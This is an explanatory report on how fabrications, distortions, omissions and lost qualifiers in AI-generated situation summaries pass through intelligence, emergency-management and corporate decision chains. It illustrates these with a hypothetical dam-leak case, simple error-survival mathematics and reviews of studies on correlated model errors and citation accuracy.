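# How errors in machine-generated situation assessments pass through human decision chains

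## What machine-generated assessments are and how they reach a decision

A machine-generated assessment is a description of a situation, and often of how dangerous it is, written wholly or partly by a language model. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to produce more text, one word or piece of a word at a time. Intelligence units, emergency managers and corporate risk teams use these programs to summarize reports that nobody has time to read in full. The decision-maker usually reads the summary, or hears someone's account of it, without opening the original reports.

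In a hypothetical case, a man calls a county's duty officer at 21:40 to say he can see water coming through the face of a dam above a small town. The officer logs the call as "unconfirmed, one caller" and sends an engineer to look. A language model condenses the evening's 300 log entries into a page that includes the line "Dam leaking; engineer on site." An analyst who comes on shift at 22:00 reads the page, adds the river level and writes that the dam is damaged. A briefer rewrites this on a slide as "Dam failure possible within hours." The county executive spends four minutes on the slide and orders the town to evacuate while the engineer is still driving to the dam.

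A decision chain is the series of people and tools that the call passes through, and a handoff is each step where a text or briefing reaches a new person or tool. There are four handoffs between the log and the county executive. Provenance is the record of where a statement came from and what happened to it on the way. Here, the statement came from one caller at 21:40, and nobody has checked what the caller said. The log contains this record but the slide does not, and the county executive thinks an engineer has seen the leak. Evacuating may still be right, since a cautious official might clear a town because of one call.

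### How the tools work

Most tools of this kind search documents before writing, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The software splits the documents into passages and gives each a numerical code, with similar codes for passages on similar subjects. When a user asks a question, the software codes it the same way and picks the passages with the closest codes. It gives these to the model with an instruction, such as to summarise the situation at the dam, and the model writes a response. GenAI.mil, the US Defense Department's platform for commercial language models, works on documents that users supply and can also draw on the web, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026).

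If the search misses a passage, that passage cannot inform the answer, however important it is, and the answer will not show that anything is missing. In the writing step, the model chooses likely next words based on the retrieved passages and its training, but nothing in that process marks which words rest on the passages and which on training. A sentence supported by three good sources can therefore read just like one supported by none. Debora Pfaff, a researcher at the US National Intelligence University, warns in *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (Pfaff, 2026), among other concerns, that machine assessments sound authoritative and that analysts may give them too much weight. Her article, published in the CIA's journal, is an argument and reports no experiment of her own.

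Designers can make the model cite the passages it uses, which helps, but larger tools often summarise more than once. *A Large-Language-Model Framework for Automated Humanitarian Situation Reporting* (Decostanzi, Mejova and Kalimeri, 2025) describes a system that turns raw documents into a finished report without a human writer. It groups the documents by topic, generates questions about them, retrieves answers with citations, summarises those answers at several levels and writes an executive summary. The program is itself a small decision chain, with several handoffs before anyone reads the output. A citation from the retrieval step helps the reader of the executive summary only if the later steps keep it.

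### Three decision chains

In intelligence work, the chain begins with the collection of material such as an agent's account, an intercepted call or a satellite picture. The collector writes it up with a note on the source. An analyst reads this alongside many other reports and writes a finished one, which reviewers go over before it reaches a commander or a minister, often through a briefer with a few minutes to speak. Pfaff describes the analyst's work as including judging how each piece of intelligence came about, choosing between competing readings and bringing out dissent.

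Models can enter this chain at several points. According to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, expects the new tools to flag trends, help draft key judgments and compare drafts with the agency's tradecraft standards. Key judgments are the short conclusions at the start of a report, which a busy minister is most likely to read. Ellis said that the tools would not do the analysts' thinking for them. Pfaff doubts this. She argues that an analyst short of time may accept the machine's text uncritically, and that the job shifts from interpreting the evidence to judging an interpretation the machine has already produced.

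Emergency management has a faster chain. Calls, sensors and field crews supply the information for a situation report, which the responding agency reissues at intervals throughout the disaster. Staff in an operations centre compare it with what hospitals, utilities and neighbouring counties tell them, then brief the official who can close a road or evacuate a town. A new issue often starts from the previous one, so an error can remain because nobody removed it. Some years ago, the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *EMOTR Task 4 Summary Report* suggested AI tools to turn situation reports into slides or videos and to reconcile conflicting information. Reconciling is riskier because disagreement between reports is a warning, and merging them into a single version removes it.

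Companies assess risk using commercial alerts, news stories, court records and regulatory filings about their suppliers, customers and the countries where they work. An analyst turns these into a risk memo. A committee with a long agenda reads the memo, or only its first paragraph, and decides whether to drop a supplier or bring staff home. These assessments are vulnerable to circular reporting, in which one original source reaches a reader by several routes and is mistaken for several sources. For example, alerts from several vendors may all be based on one news story. Intelligence services have the same problem when agents repeat each other.

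The chains also differ in how easily the person at the end can reach the original source. A county executive can call the engineer. A committee can ask for the filing but seldom has the time. A minister cannot call the agent and depends entirely on what the people in between have kept.

### Kinds of error

Five kinds of error can enter the text at any handoff, whether a person or a machine does the writing.

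| Kind of error | Meaning | At the dam |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | A statement that no source supports; many writers call it a hallucination | "A second caller confirmed the leak." There was one caller. |
| Distortion | A statement that has a source but changes its meaning | "Engineer on site." The engineer is on the way. |
| Omission | A fact in the sources that the reader needed and the summary left out | The log also has a notice that the dam's operator is testing an outlet that evening. |
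| Lost qualifier | The disappearance of wording that limits a statement, such as "unconfirmed", "one source says" or "likely" | "Unconfirmed, one caller" drops out. |
| Wrong attribution | A statement credited to a source that did not make it | "The dam's operator reports a leak." A passer-by reported it. |

These types of error overlap. A lost qualifier is an omission that also distorts what remains, but it deserves its own name because losing even one word can change the meaning so much. Without "unconfirmed", a rumour reads as an event. The usual measure of a summary is faithfulness, the degree to which it contains only what its sources support, but this does little to measure omission. A perfectly faithful summary can leave out the test at the dam, and it can be false if the caller mistook spray for a leak.

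Omission is the hardest of the five for a recipient to notice, because there is nothing on the page to doubt. Joe Kochan, who runs a consortium of wireless companies that work with the Pentagon, gave an example at a June 2026 event whose transcript appears in Hudson Institute's *Winning the Innovation Competition* (2026). He said a government office had put a language model into its email system for security reasons, and it was stripping attachments from messages to his organisation. The senders did not realise this until they asked Kochan about something they had sent, but the reader of a summary is not usually asked about the facts it left out.

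A decisive claim is a statement that would change the decision if it were false. The county executive's decision might change if "engineer on site" were false, but it would not change if the time of the call were wrong. A checker with ten minutes should spend them on decisive claims.

### Text, belief and action

An error in a text can lead to a mistaken belief and then to a wrong action, but these are three separate stages. "Engineer on site" is an error as soon as the model writes it, even if nobody reads it. It becomes a belief when the analyst accepts it. People who work with machines are prone to accepting such errors because of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. The error leads to a wrong action when the county executive signs the order because of it.

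An error at one step may not affect the next. The analyst may know that the drive takes an hour and strike the line out. The county executive may believe the line but decide to evacuate on the river level alone, in which case the error changes nothing. Accurate text can also do harm if a reader misses the word "unconfirmed" and acts on the claim as if it were confirmed. The rate of bad decisions therefore cannot be inferred from the rate of wrong statements. If a model gets one statement in twenty wrong, the share of decisions that go wrong could be far lower, because most statements are not decisive and some readers check. It could also be higher, because a single assessment may contain dozens of statements and inform many decisions.

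### How widely organisations use them

The fullest public figures come from the US Defense Department, which also calls itself the Department of War. It opened GenAI.mil in December 2025 with Google's Gemini models. *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported in September that the department had since added ChatGPT and Grok. The platform passed a million unique users within two months, according to the Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*. In May 2026 Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, told a House subcommittee that it had over 1.2 million. His *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026) added that the platform had deployed more than 60,000 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence.

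Later figures are harder to reconcile. At the Hudson Institute event on 12 June, Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, said that 1.5 million people were using AI every day, compared with 80,000 users of any kind the previous December. CDAO, the Chief Digital and AI Office that Stanley heads, gave a similar figure of over 1.6 million, but for everyone who had used the platform in its first six months. According to *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026), another senior official, James Mazol, said in September that 1.7 million people had used it at some point and about half a million used it "pretty much every day". Michael's figure for daily use was therefore almost certainly too high, by a factor of about three. *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use* (Rogelberg, 2026) repeated the 1.5 million but left out "every day", which happened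 to remove the error.

Within two days of Mazol's remarks, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported an even larger figure of more than two million users in a week. Mazol's total may have been some weeks old, or the officials may have counted different things. Either way, roughly half or more of the department's workforce has tried the platform, and a much smaller group relies on it daily.

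Some of them use it to write reports to Congress. Rogelberg cites a Government Accountability Office count showing that the number of reports Congress requires from the department rose from 500 in 2000 to about 1,400 in 2020. As an illustration, without naming a particular report, Michael described an official who loads all the papers for an annual report into the tool and gets a draft in five hours instead of the 200 hours of staff time it would otherwise take. Another official, Jacob Glassman, had earlier told of a short-staffed team that used GenAI.mil to produce a report to Congress in about a week, which the team itself judged its best in five years. Not every such report is a situation assessment, but the information takes the same route, from office files through a model and a few reviewers to legislators who will not see the files. Staff presumably spent part of those 200 hours reading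 the papers, so a team that saves nearly all of that time has to set aside other time to check the draft.

Dan Patt, who interviewed Michael at Hudson, asked about hallucinations. Michael replied that everything carries risk, that 50,000 people had signed up for an hour of training, and that the department had written policies, much as it has for web browsers. The comparison works for misuse, because people can look up forbidden things with either tool, but it does not answer Patt's question. A browser shows a page with its publisher and address, while a model can return a sentence without either. By Michael's own figures, about one user in thirty had signed up for the training. He also stressed that he was talking about the average employee and not about troops in a combat command, as DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026) reported. That boundary is moving,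 because the department plans to put frontier models on its secret and top secret networks too, as Mazol said in September.

There are reports of AI milestones at intelligence agencies, but no usage rates. Ellis said that the CIA had more than 300 AI projects in 2025 and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) described a report with no human involvement, which is a stronger claim than the one in Defense One's account of the speech. By mid-2025, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, was producing AI-generated intelligence so routinely that it had designed a standard notice to tell readers that the material "has not been touched by human hands", as the agency's director put it in Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*. According to Stanley, Maven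 Smart System, a military platform that pools intelligence and targeting data, had over 50,000 users in May, from operators in the field up to the President. However, Maven grew out of software for scanning drone video, so that is not a count of people reading machine-written prose.

The available figures for emergency management count the AI products on offer. Aspen Digital's *AI for Disasters and Emergencies* (2026) cites a count by the research organisation RAND of 1,179 relevant products from 717 companies, and finds that many agencies lack the capacity and the trust to use them responsibly. RAND's *AI and the Future of Emergency Management* reports that about half the products were built for emergency management or have a record of use in it, while more than 40 percent are general-purpose tools. Aspen Digital's *Practitioner Perspectives and the Potential of AI in Emergency Management*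 (2026) lists knowing what is going on, in time to decide, as managers' top difficulty. Some managers already use AI to summarise their situation reports, according to an HSToday column, *The AI for Disasters + Emergencies (AIDE) Report*, but nobody has published how many.

Corporate risk teams' use of AI is the least visible of all. Rogelberg reports that the US Census Bureau's business survey found 19.5 percent of firms using AI in May 2026, and 36.1 percent among establishments with more than 250 employees. Because these figures cover AI for any purpose, they are at best an upper bound on its use for risk memos. Even that bound may be too low, since an analyst can paste a filing into a chatbot without telling whoever fills in the survey.

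## Theory: when errors survive, multiply or get caught

Usage figures do not show how many false claims reach a decision. That depends on how often handoffs create false claims and how often someone catches them, and a simple model combines the two rates. Suppose each handoff turns a true claim false with probability e. A check at the same handoff then finds any false claim, old or new, with probability d and puts it right. If p(t) is the share of claims that are false after t handoffs, then:

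p(t) = (1 − d) × [p(t−1) + e × (1 − p(t−1))]

The square brackets contain the claims that were already false plus the true ones that have just become false. Multiplying by 1 − d leaves the ones the check missed.

Suppose a chain of five handoffs starts with only true claims, and each handoff makes 2 percent of the true claims false. With no checking, the share of false claims at the end is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6 percent. If each handoff also catches 30 percent of false claims, the share is 1.4 percent after the first handoff, then 2.4, 3.0, 3.5 and 3.8 percent. In a longer chain, the share would keep rising without checks, but with them it would level off at about 4.5 percent, where each handoff removes as many false claims as it adds.

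If an assessment makes 40 claims, each with an independent probability p of being false, the chance that at least one is false is 1 − (1 − p)⁴⁰. This is about 98 percent without checks and 79 percent with them, when p is 3.8 percent. The checks cut the average number of false claims from nearly four to one and a half, but most assessments still contain at least one. Whether a decisive claim is false matters more to the county executive in the dam example, and there may be only three decisive claims.

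| Checking at each of five handoffs | Share of claims false at the end | At least one false among 40 claims | At least one false among 3 decisive claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 98% | 26% |
| Catches 30% of new errors only | 6.8% | 94% | 19% |
| Catches 18% of all errors | 5.6% | 90% | 16% |
| Catches 30% of all errors | 3.8% | 79% | 11% |
| Catches 88% of all errors | 0.3% | 10% | 1% |

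The row for "new errors only" describes a common way of checking. The briefer compares the slide with the analyst's page, finds "engineer on site" in both and approves it. This check can catch errors the briefer has just made, but it misses errors from earlier handoffs because they appear in both versions. The share of false claims therefore never settles at a stable level. To catch old errors, a checker has to compare the text with the original log or know something that contradicts it.

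Few measurements of d exist for chains of this kind. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, had AI agents play small puzzle games with hidden rules, each leaving a note of at most 300 characters for the next. When a note got a rule wrong, the next note corrected it in 16 percent of cases for one OpenAI model and 20 percent for another. These agents had fresh evidence from their own game, while a briefer with a slide has none. Puzzle rules are very different from flood reports, so the table's 18 percent is only a rough guide, but it suggests that 30 percent is not a pessimistic assumption.

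### Checkers with the same blind spot

Adding reviewers helps only if they catch errors that the first one missed. Three independent reviewers who each catch half of the errors together miss 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 percent. If they all miss the same half, they do no better than one reviewer. Their misses will overlap if, for example, all three read the page about the dam without the log. They may all spot an impossible river level, but none of them can see that the engineer is still on the road.

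Most real cases probably fall between these extremes. Suppose that with probability ρ (rho) the reviewers all catch or all miss an error together, and that otherwise they work independently. At ρ = 0.5, three reviewers who each miss half of the errors will all miss 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 12.5, or about 31 percent. Ten reviewers will still miss about 25 percent, whereas ten independent ones would miss about one error in a thousand. Adding more reviewers cannot lower the rate below 25 percent, because they all miss those errors together.

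The same problem arises between the writer and the checker. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, model chains of language-model steps with a checker between them. If the checker catches a share q of errors under good conditions, and shares the cause of the writer's mistake with probability ρ, its effective catch rate is q(1 − ρ). A checker that catches 80 percent of errors under good conditions therefore catches only 40 percent if it shares the cause half the time. In their main example of majority voting, each voter fails with probability ε, and with probability ρ the voters all succeed or fail together. No number of voters can then push the failure rate below ρε. They note that other patterns of dependence with the same average correlation can have a higher or lower floor, so measuring the correlation only bounds the floor.

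Language models share errors, at least on questions with known answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, where random choice would give 33 percent. On a second set, with 349 models, the rate was 42 percent against 13 percent by chance. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even if they came from different companies, which makes two good models less useful as checks on each other. In the same study, a model used to mark other models' answers overrated those weaker than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given.

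*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions and shows how shared errors weaken a majority vote. The models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4 percent of questions, but voting gave no way to identify which one.

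Forecasts are closer to situation assessments. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three models from different companies for probabilities on 568 questions whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors correlated at 0.77 on average, while Spiro cites 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Under the usual formula for correlated errors of equal size, averaging three such model forecasts reduces random error about as much as averaging 1.2 independent ones. For three people whose errors correlate at 0.2, the equivalent is 2.1 independent forecasts. The models were of the GPT-4o generation, and newer ones may differ, but Kim and colleagues found that accuracy and shared error rise together, which gives no reason to expect an improvement.

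None of these studies had a model compare a summary with its source. A checker that has the log does not need to recall anything, and its mistakes may be less like the writer's. Giving reviewers different material is therefore likely to help more than having different reviewers read the same page.

### One report counted three times

Circular reporting is the same failure in the evidence. Suppose an analyst puts the chance that the dam is leaking at 10 percent, or odds of 1 to 9. A report then arrives that is four times as likely if the dam is leaking as if it is not. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by this factor, called the likelihood ratio, giving new odds of 4 to 9, or a probability of 4/13 (about 31 percent).

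If two more reports of the same strength come from people who saw the dam independently, the analyst should multiply the odds by four twice more. The odds become 64 to 9, or about 88 percent, which would be a sound basis for evacuating. Now suppose the other two reports are a radio bulletin and a police message that both repeat the original caller. They add no evidence, so the right figure is still 31 percent, but an analyst who does not know where they came from will do the calculation correctly and arrive at 88. With five copies, the analyst would arrive at more than 99 percent.

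Engineers who combine readings from sensor networks call this data incest, according to *Interactive Sensing and Decision Making in Social Networks* (2014). A receiver that treats its neighbours' beliefs as independent will multiply them together and rescale the result so that it adds up to one. *Dynamics of Information Diffusion and Social Sensing* (2014) labels this formula "WRONG!"

Multiplying beliefs also counts the shared starting point several times, which can mislead in the other direction. If three analysts each start at 10 percent and rise to 31 percent after reading different, independent reports, multiplying their odds gives 64 to 729, or about 8 percent. The result is lower than where any of them started because the low prior is counted three times. Double counting therefore exaggerates whatever the sources have in common, whether that is reassuring or alarming.

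The remedy is to count shared evidence only once. Chu and Shen (2026) tested this in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* with three AI agents that each had a private sensor reading and all saw the same inspection of a machine. A formula that combined their probabilities and removed the repeated inspection gave the exact right answer for all 32 possible patterns of readings. This was possible because the private readings were independent given the machine's true state, and the formula had a forecast based on the shared evidence alone.

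Without that access the correction may be impossible. *Online Reputation and Polling Systems* (2015) analyzes a network in which the last receiver gets estimates that already contain the first sender's estimate. The receiver can remove the double counting completely by adding up what it gets and subtracting the surplus copies of the first estimate. If there is no direct link from the first sender to the last receiver, the receiver has no separate first estimate to subtract and cannot remove the double counting exactly. The county executive is in this position. The slide may rest on one caller or three, and without provenance nobody at the end of the chain can subtract the repeats.

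### What a summary has dropped

A result from information theory, the data processing inequality, sets a limit on what any reader can get from a summary. Let Y stand for what is really happening at the dam, C for the full log and M for the page that a language model writes from it. If the page depends on the dam only through the log, then:

I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C)

Here I is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another on average. The page cannot contain more information about the dam than the log did, and the slide, written from the page, cannot contain more than the page.

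Suppose that half of all calls about water at the dam come during outlet tests and are harmless, the other half are real leaks, and the log records every test. Someone who reads the log can always tell which kind of call it is, so the log provides one bit of information on this question. If the page reads "Dam leaking" in both cases, it provides zero bits. A better model or a more careful analyst working from that page alone still couldn't tell a test from a leak, because the page is the same either way.

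Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, prove that the best decision from the full material is never worse than the best decision from a summary of it. Anyone with the full material could write the summary and then decide exactly as its reader would. The two decisions are equally good when the summary omits only irrelevant details, such as the duty officer's lunch order.

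A probability is also a summary, and even an accurate one can leave out the facts needed for a decision. In another test by Chu and Shen, one agent knew which connector a customer had ordered and another knew which one had arrived. With two equally likely types, each agent correctly put the chance of a match at 50 percent whatever it saw. Combining those probabilities doesn't show whether the connectors match, but sharing the connector types does. Across 60 orders with several such attributes, pooling probabilities gave the right answer for 44, while sharing the underlying facts gave it for all 60. Similarly, two offices that each report "medium risk" to their superiors may together hold the facts needed to determine the actual risk.

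The inequality describes an ideal reader, but nobody can read 300 log entries in the county executive's four minutes. *PACE* (2026) names two conditions for using the inequality to argue against chains of AI agents: the single reader and the chain get the same total amount of reasoning, and the single reader does not get worse as the material gets longer. The second condition often fails. Anchan and Sen had an AI model reconcile ledgers, either in one long run or as a chain of short runs that handed over notes. From separate measurements, they predicted that the chain would start to outperform the single run at about ten transactions. The chain did better at 20, 50 and 100, the only lengths they tested, and its success rate was within nine percentage points of the prediction each time. Summaries can therefore improve decisions if the reader would otherwise lose track, even though they destroy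 information.

The quality of the summariser therefore matters. *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?* (2026) cut facts needed in later steps from the messages between AI agents, and every model performed worse. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design* (He, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) varied the size of a summarising model and of the model that answered questions from its summaries. On a set of invented patient records, a larger summariser raised accuracy by 60 percent, while an answering model almost six times larger raised it by at most 12 percent. Nearly two thirds of the summariser's errors were omissions of the answer or of details needed to reach it, which a better answering model cannot restore.

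New evidence or a return to the sources does help. The analyst who knows from elsewhere that the drive to the dam takes an hour can question "engineer on site". Liu tested a return to the sources in a version of the puzzle chain where whoever wrote the next note could read the full record of earlier games, though the note itself stayed at 300 characters. On the ten puzzles where each model had lost most through handoffs, access to the record recovered 70 and 82 percent of the loss for the two strongest models and 40 percent for a weaker one. The one model tested on all 56 puzzles recovered about 61 percent. Telling the writers to mark what they had verified, or to keep a ledger of open questions, did not recover the loss.

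### When a check is worth its cost

Going back to the sources takes time, and nobody can do it for every claim. *Position* (2026), a paper on coordinating AI agents, states the principle from decision theory: seek more information only when its expected value exceeds its cost. For a single claim, this means that a check pays when

chance of error × loss from acting on it × chance of catching it > cost of the check

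Suppose there is a 4 percent chance that "engineer on site" is false, and that acting on it in that case would cost $500,000 on average. Phoning the engineer would reveal the error nine times in ten, so the call is worth 0.04 × $500,000 × 0.9, or $18,000, and takes a few minutes of the duty officer's time. If there is also a 4 percent chance that the page gives the wrong time for the original call, and correcting that later would cost $200, the same check is worth $7.20. Decisive claims are the ones to check because acting on errors in them causes larger losses.

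The delay from a check also counts against it. If the dam may fail within the hour, people could die because of a ten-minute phone call, so it makes sense to open the shelters and warn the nearest streets while making the call. The value of a second check also depends on the first. After the phone call, the remaining chance of error is about 0.4 percent, so another equally good and independent check would be worth roughly $1,800, while having a colleague reread the same page would add almost nothing.

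The rule leaves out false alarms. If a check catches 90 percent of false claims but also flags 5 percent of true ones, then among 1,000 claims, 40 of them false, it raises 36 correct alarms and 48 mistaken ones. Staff who find that most alarms are mistaken may start to ignore them. The rule also treats the organisation as one person, but the reviewer spends the ten minutes and the town bears the loss. A reviewer who expects three colleagues to look at the same claim has even less reason to make the call.

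### Why people miss rare errors

As tools improve, people find fewer errors per check and become worse at finding those that remain. Psychologists have studied this in visual search, where people look for a weapon in an X-ray image or a tumour on a scan. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence before saying that one was present, a shift of 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from other things did not reliably change. The paper cites studies which found that making targets rarer could raise the share missed from 10 percent to between 30 and 40 percent.

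Most of the rare-target conditions had a target in 2 to 5 percent of cases, close to the share of false claims in the worked example. The comparison is limited because a reader checking prose can think about each sentence and look things up. Smaller studies reported larger effects, so the average effect is probably too high. The shift was greater when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. Analysts seldom find out that quickly, if at all, which may protect them somewhat from this bias while leaving them unaware of their mistakes.

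*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation, based on an experiment with 60 people. If attention is the main problem, shorter sessions might help more than reminders that errors exist. Remedies have mostly disappointed so far. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including slower responses and two people searching together. Only short bursts with many targets and immediate feedback increased detection, but they also increased false alarms. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that rewards helped people notice rare targets, but rarity had the stronger effect.

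In the error-survival model, a fall in vigilance means that the catch rate d drops when the error rate e does. Suppose a tool has an error rate of 2 percent and staff catch 30 percent of errors at each handoff. After five handoffs, 3.8 percent of claims are false. If a new tool halves the error rate to 1 percent, but staff trust it so much that they stop checking, 4.9 percent of claims are false. If the new tool instead cuts the error rate to 0.5 percent and the catch rate drops only to 10 percent, 1.8 percent are false. That is lower than the old tool's 3.8 percent, but nearly twice the 1 percent that would result if vigilance had not changed.

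### Reason's layers of defence

Because any single check can fail, organisations usually use several. The best-known account of this is the psychologist James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* (Perneger, 2005) describes it as a series of barriers between a hazard and the people it could harm. Each barrier has weaknesses, like the holes in a slice of cheese, which open and close at random. Harm follows when the holes happen to line up. In a decision chain, the barriers might be the tool's citations, the analyst, the briefer and the executive's questions.

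If the tool, the analyst, the briefer and the executive each let through 10 percent of errors independently, only one error in 10,000 would reach the decision. That figure makes layered review reassuring, but it holds only if the layers fail independently. If the tool's page cites no sources, the other three may pass whatever the tool got wrong, and one error in ten would then reach the decision.

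Reason's own concepts help to explain how this happens. *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide*, a review, sets out his distinction between active failures, the slips and violations of front-line workers, and latent failures, such as poor management decisions or flawed technology. A tool that strips out sources and a deadline that leaves every reviewer four minutes are both latent failures, and either can open a hole in several slices at once. Perneger notes that Reason's diagrams of the 1990s included causal pathways and that the simplified version of 2000 removed them. The objection about independence therefore applies more strongly to the popular picture of the model than to Reason's own theory.

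The Swiss cheese model still influences what people do after an accident. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* classes it as a chain-of-event model and warns that a model's assumptions shape any analysis that uses it. Investigators who look for one hole per slice may recommend one repair per slice and leave in place the cause the holes share. Perneger asked 85 health-care quality professionals who knew the model how to make a system safer. About 89 percent chose plugging a hole and 32 percent chose adding a slice. Both answers fit the metaphor, but adding another slice of the same kind will not help if every slice has a hole in the same place.

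### Where the model may fail

The assumption most likely to fail is that the catch rate is constant. Checkers' vigilance changes with the tool's record, and a checker near the end of the chain usually has less to compare the text with than one near the start. The error rate is probably not constant either. Condensing 300 entries into a page leaves more room for error than copying a page onto a slide, and a qualifier may be easier to lose than a figure such as a river level. If the claims that decisions depend on are more easily distorted than the rest, the average share of false claims understates the danger.

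Claims in one assessment are not independent either. A system that misreads one report may get five sentences wrong. Suppose the 40 claims come in eight groups of five that are true or false together. With 3.8 percent of claims false, the chance that an assessment contains any error drops from 79 to about 27 percent, but assessments with errors contain nearly six false claims on average. Finding one error in such a text therefore makes it more likely that nearby claims are false too. The theoretical model also does not account for omissions.

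Because of these weaknesses, the percentages are illustrations, and the predictions about direction are more useful. Anchan and Sen also predict, but have not tested, that the same automatic checker should catch more errors when it starts fresh at a handoff than when it reviews its own work in the same session.

| Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| False claims level off when checkers compare each version with the sources, and keep accumulating when they compare it only with the previous version | Both kinds of chain end with similar shares of false claims |
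| Reviewers without the sources miss largely the same errors | Their misses overlap no more than chance would produce |
| People grow more confident when one report reaches them by several routes | Repetition leaves their confidence unchanged |
| Rewriting a summary from the original record restores more than giving the writer better instructions | Better instructions restore as much |
| People catch a smaller share of errors as a tool becomes more accurate | The share they catch stays the same or rises |

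## Tests of the tools alone: false statements, omissions and untraceable sources

In the error-survival model, each handoff turns 2 percent of true claims false. Tests of the tools alone can replace this assumption with measurements for the handoff in which a language model turns source documents into a page. In a typical test, researchers give the language model some documents and a task, and people compare the result with the documents. Some testers count citations, while others count facts or whole answers, so error rates from different tests are rarely directly comparable.

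### Citation precision and recall

When a tool cites its sources, a tester can look up each citation. Citation precision is the share of citations that support their sentence, and citation recall is the share of sentences that their citations fully support. Suppose a model condenses part of the dam log into four sentences with five citations:

| Sentence on the page | Log entry it cites | Does the entry support it? |
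|---|---|---|
| "A caller reported water on the face of the dam at 21:40." | 212: the call | Yes |
| "The road below the dam is open." | 187: patrol finds the road open | Yes |
| (same sentence) | 190: power cut in the next valley | No |
| "The river stands at 3.1 metres." | 201: gauge reading of 3.1 metres | Yes |
| "An engineer is on site." | 214: engineer leaves the depot | No |

Three of the five citations support their sentence, so precision is 60 percent. Three of the four sentences have full support, so recall is 75 percent. The entry about the power cut lowers precision but not recall, because another entry already supports the sentence about the road. The sentence "An engineer is on site" lowers both.

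If the model drops the engineer and the stray citation, both scores rise to 100 percent. The page then has three accurate, well-sourced sentences but still omits the notice that the dam's operator is testing an outlet that evening. The county executive may need that notice more than anything else in the log. Neither score counts missing facts, so a tool can raise its scores by writing less.

### Humanitarian situation reports

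Decostanzi and colleagues used both measures on their automatic reporting system. They ran it on 13 events, including floods in Afghanistan, gang violence in Haiti and riots in the UK, each covering one country for one week. The system worked from 1,117 documents, with 47 to 143 per event. GPT-4o wrote the questions and the topic summaries, and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered the questions from retrieved passages. About a dozen people then marked ten answers per event. Together, these answers contained 983 claims and 1,146 citations.

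Citation precision was 76.3 percent and citation recall 76.4 percent. In both cases, the markers found partial support for another 5.9 percent. Nearly one claim in four therefore lacked full support. Answers contained between seven and eight claims on average, so if the claims without full support were spread randomly, about 87 percent of answers would contain at least one. The paper's text gives the share of claims with no support as 13.4 percent, but its table implies 17.7 percent.

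A claim without support is not necessarily false. When the researchers sorted the faulty citations by hand, they classed 5.1 percent of all citations as incorrect, 4.5 percent as inferred, 4.3 percent as unnecessary and 3.0 percent as hallucinations. An unnecessary citation only wastes the reader's time. An inferred citation accompanies a claim that the model pieced together from several passages, none of which states it. Such a claim may well be true. Hallucinations are fabrications, and their rate is not far from the 2 percent in the error-survival model. The true rate of false claims could be much higher, because nobody established how many of the other unsupported claims were wrong.

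These scores presumably include some automatic repair. After the model wrote an answer, software looked for the retrieved passage that best matched each claim and corrected the citation. It gave 80 percent of the weight to words the claim and the passage shared, and 20 percent to how close the passage was in meaning to the question. Shared words are weak evidence that a passage supports a claim. "Engineer on site" and "engineer not yet on site" share three out of five words, although they contradict each other.

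The markers judged 86.3 percent of the answers relevant to their question. Many of the rest were responses to questions that the documents did not answer. The model often wrote that the information was missing and then speculated anyway, which is risky in a decision chain because the next person to shorten the text may keep the speculation and cut the caveat. Other answers were accurate but uninformative. When asked which specific warnings aviation authorities had received about a volcano in Indonesia, the model wrote that the country's volcanology agency had issued a warning for them, and cited a source. Such an answer can score 100 percent on both citation measures without telling a pilot what the warning said.

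Newer models have since replaced both, so the rates are probably out of date. The way the system selects its material matters more, because switching to a better model would not change it.

### Facts that never reach the page

The system answers only questions that it generates. GPT-4o proposes questions about each group of passages, software removes duplicates and keeps a sample of six, and Gemini then discards any that it classifies as too political, too long-term, too vague or about another country. In a test on 200 questions, this filter kept 76 percent of those that the researchers would have kept. The executive summary draws only on paragraphs that the system used for its answers, so a fact that none of the remaining questions covers will probably be missing from it.

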